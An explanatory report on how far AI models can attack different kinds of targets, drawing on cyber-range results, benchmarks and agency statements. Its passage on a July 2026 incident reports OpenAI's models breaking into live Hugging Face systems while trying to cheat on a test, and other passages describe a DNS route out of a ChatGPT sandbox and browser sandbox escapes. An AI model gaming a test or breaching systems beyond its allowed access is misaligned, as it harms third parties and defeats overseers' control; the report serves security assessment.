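| Isolated network | An infected device or a person with access | Always, because the attacker has to get across the gap |
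| Encrypted traffic | The sender's or receiver's device | The attacker has only a recording |
| Secure chip | Software that can ask the chip to use its key | The attacker wants a copy of the key |

### Websites, cloud services and smart contracts

Breaching most websites takes only a web attack, the type of attack with which AI has the longest record of real successes. The main uncertainty is whether AI could breach a particular site, because agents still miss many flaws that can be recognized only by knowing how the business intended the site to work.

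Cloud services have an additional barrier because the provider has to isolate customers who share machines. AISI describes a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a misconfigured platform to reach other users' data. The attack combined five steps, needed no action from the victim and cost less than £150 in model usage to find. AISI's engineers understood the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This result from one misconfigured platform doesn't show that models can break the isolation between customers of a major cloud provider.

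Smart contracts, the programs that control cryptocurrency, often contain logic mistakes like those on websites. Conditions are better for an AI attacking a smart contract because, when the code is public, it can rehearse the theft on a private copy and see immediately whether the money moved.

Anthropic's SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model receives a contract's code and has to find and exploit a flaw in it. Anthropic mainly measures how much simulated money the model steals, while Epoch AI measures the share of contracts it exploits within eight attempts. Epoch AI gives Mythos Preview a score of 100% because Anthropic said the model had exploited every vulnerability tested.

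Thieves had already stolen from every contract in the set, and the training data may have included accounts of the thefts. The score therefore doesn't show how often the model would find a flaw in a new contract, which may not have one. But a thief could scan thousands of new contracts and would need only one that has a flaw and holds enough money.

### Browsers and phones

An attacker who wants to take over a computer through a web page usually has to corrupt the browser's memory and then escape its sandbox, so the attack usually fails if the sandbox holds. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US policy institute IAPS, describes a test by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox and gain greater control of the operating system. Anthropic says this would have taken experts weeks. GPT-6 Astra later did something similar in OpenAI's tests.

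In a more modest example from Irregular, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date phone could also change or delete them. A malicious app could use this to hide a bank's fraud warning, but the phone's owner would first have to install the app and let it read messages.

The main uncertainty is how often complete attacks work. OpenAI and Anthropic have described successful attacks without giving a success rate, and Irregular saw no successes against fully hardened targets.

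### Company networks

An attack on a company can start with a web flaw, a stolen password or an infected laptop, so attackers rarely depend on one class of attack. But they usually have to move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. AISI's cyber ranges test this skill.

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its earlier paper, put the figure at 14. Progress has been fast:

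| Model | Token limit per run | Average steps completed | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

The last result comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over the whole network. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* makes the slightly weaker claim that the two models "nearly complete" the simulation. Both descriptions would fit an average just below 32 steps.

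This range is easier to attack than a well-run company network because it has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. The range has stronger security controls, and AISI didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

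| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

GPT-5.6 Sol could take over the weakly defended network but failed on this one, so the stronger controls made a difference. That difference disappeared within months, when the next models arrived. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

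The result is stronger evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but could not trick anyone.

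The most important omission is a security team. Zero Energy had automatic defences, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. If a company does this well, an attacker has to avoid detection, and models have improved little at that. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on Irregular's long attack scenarios, but only from 51% to 52% on its evasion tasks. If an attack takes 15 hours, defenders who notice it also have time to react.

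In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a test that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques as ordinary and the lack of human direction as new. A single breach can't show how often such attacks would work.

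Human attackers already use AI against live networks too. IAPS describes a reported campaign in early 2026 in which one person used AI to automate attacks on nine Mexican government organisations. In less than two months, the attacker took over hundreds of servers and copied hundreds of millions of citizen records.

### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run the equipment in power grids, water treatment plants and similar facilities. Attackers can often reach these systems through the owner's office network, so ordinary hacking skills matter here too. To cause a particular kind of damage, an attacker must also understand the equipment.

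AISI's "Cooling Tower" range has seven steps. In the tests up to February 2026, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run completed three. The later version of Mythos Preview finished all seven in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Every other model that Epoch AI lists failed all ten attempts. These appear to be the latest published rates for this range.

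The main uncertainty is how well one simulated system represents real plants, which use many kinds of equipment, some of it decades old. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects the country to face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*). The agency sees many real incidents, but its forecast doesn't measure what models can do.

### Isolated networks

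Some organisations keep their most sensitive computers on a network with no connection to any other. An attacker needs an employee, an infected device or a compromised supplier to reach that network. No AI appears to have done this in a published test. Zero Energy had no internet access, but the models started inside it.

The gap also deprives an agent of feedback. Someone who sends in a program on a USB stick may have to prepare the whole attack in advance, without knowing exactly what the program will find. An agent could work inside the network only if its model ran on a computer there.

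The main uncertainty is whether the network is really isolated. SANS Internet Storm Center gives an example from ChatGPT, which runs code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed DNS queries, the requests that computers use to look up web addresses. Researchers at the security company Check Point hid data in these queries to communicate in both directions. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026. If software enforces the isolation, an attacker can exploit a flaw in that software without needing anyone to cross a physical gap.

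### Encrypted traffic

The easiest way to read someone's encrypted messages is usually to break into their device, where the messages are readable no matter how strong the cipher is. But an eavesdropper who has only a recording of them must break the encryption or get the key.

Until the end of November 2026, public results gave little reason to worry about AI attacks on cryptography. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

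Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the cryptographic weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November. The NCSC's chief technical officer, whose agency had been briefed, called the discovery new and valid. The companies won't publish their methods.

This makes the published record a less reliable guide to what AI can do against ciphers. It still contains no practical break of a widely used cipher, but the strongest results may now be secret. None of these accounts identifies the affected algorithms or the resources an attack would need, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses are close to practical use or far from it, like the attack on seven-round AES.

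In its guidance, the NSA, the US agency responsible for securing classified networks, told operators of these networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. But none of those methods is currently approved for such networks, and the NSA didn't say that anyone had weakened them. It also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure for systems that can't change yet, which suggests it doesn't expect RSA keys of that size to be broken soon.

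Even an attack that is slow or years away matters for information that must stay secret for a long time. Suppose a hospital sends records in 2026 that should remain private for 20 years. If an attack becomes practical in 2040, anyone who recorded the traffic could read them, even if the hospital changed its encryption in 2027. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, while US government agencies have until 2035 to finish.

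### Secure chips

A secure chip uses a key without revealing it. Copying the key usually takes a physical or side-channel attack, and no published trial shows an AI doing this to a secure chip. Nobody knows how much AI would help an attacker who already had the necessary laboratory equipment.

Many attackers don't need a copy of the key, though. Malware on an unlocked phone might be able to send the chip a payment to approve, just as the banking app would. The chip still limits the damage, because the attacker can use the key only while the malware has access to the phone. Some chips also require a fingerprint or a button press each time, which makes the attack harder.

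### How much protection the gaps give

One view is that AI's uneven abilities keep the best-protected targets safe. Astra solved none of Irregular's "elite" challenges, models have barely improved at avoiding detection, and no AI has shown that it can copy a key from a secure chip. SANS Internet Storm Center adds that the strongest models solve only about 10–20% of tasks on exploitation tests such as ExploitGym, but Astra scored 42.4% in the autumn.

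The opposite view is that attackers rarely need the difficult classes of attack, because common software flaws and stolen passwords already open most targets. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

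Those attacks are mostly evidence about badly defended organisations, because attackers tend to choose easy targets. A criminal who tries 10,000 companies with a 2% chance of success at each can expect about 200 victims and has no reason to attack a bank's secure chips. Zero Energy is better evidence about well-defended networks. It supports the pessimistic view, because two models took over a hardened network without breaking a cipher or touching any hardware.

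AI's weakness at physical and side-channel attacks gives most companies little protection. It does protect targets that can only be breached by those attacks, such as a key that exists only inside a chip. Physical isolation also helps, as long as nobody connects an infected device to the isolated system. Well-monitored company networks are the hardest to judge, because nobody has published a test of the best models against a security team that is actively responding to the attack.

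### Patching speed

Many of the flaws that let attackers into company networks already have patches, so the danger depends partly on how soon organisations install them. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026.

The real fall is probably smaller. The average covers only flaws that someone has exploited. If it groups them by disclosure date, the 2026 figure, unlike the 2018 figure, can't yet include flaws that attackers will exploit a year after disclosure. But attackers clearly can act within hours, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it turned a newly published fix into an attack.

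A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a company installs updates every *T* days, each flaw becomes public on a random day in that cycle, and a patch is available immediately. If attackers need *d* days to build an exploit, and *d* is less than *T*, the company is exposed for an average of

(T − d)² / 2T

days per flaw. With IAPS's figures for 2025 and 2026, this gives:

| Update schedule | Exploit after 23 days | Exploit after 20 hours |
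|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | Less than 1 day | 14 days |
| Every 90 days | 25 days | 44 days |

Under these assumptions, updating monthly is no longer fast enough to stop most attackers. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

Many organisations can't patch that fast. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial systems, in which only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about stopping their equipment. Some older machines no longer receive patches.

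Software makers are fixing flaws much faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting the newly found flaws.

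### Hacking skill and strategic power

A government that can break into more systems doesn't automatically gain power over its rivals. It may want to stay hidden for years or shut down a power grid at a chosen moment, and Zero Energy didn't test either ability. The victim can also disconnect machines, restore backups and close the flaw, so an attack that works once may not work again.

Intelligence agencies have long collected zero-days, or secret software flaws, for use against important targets. AI could make these flaws less valuable. IAPS points out that if many groups can find the same flaw, somebody else may use it or report it first. But a state with enough computing power could search a target's software for a new flaw whenever it needed one, instead of relying on a collection.

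The countries and companies with the best models may not keep their lead for long. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. It warned that this lag may not hold for the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Open models are also cheap to run. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model may not get nearly as far.

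Defenders can use the same models, and it isn't clear who gains more. Epoch AI thought in July that the most capable models had so far mainly helped defenders, because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to the models' hacking abilities. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers would benefit more, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. A company that lets an agent change its systems has to deal with the agent's mistakes, while an attacker who accidentally breaks a server can move on to another.
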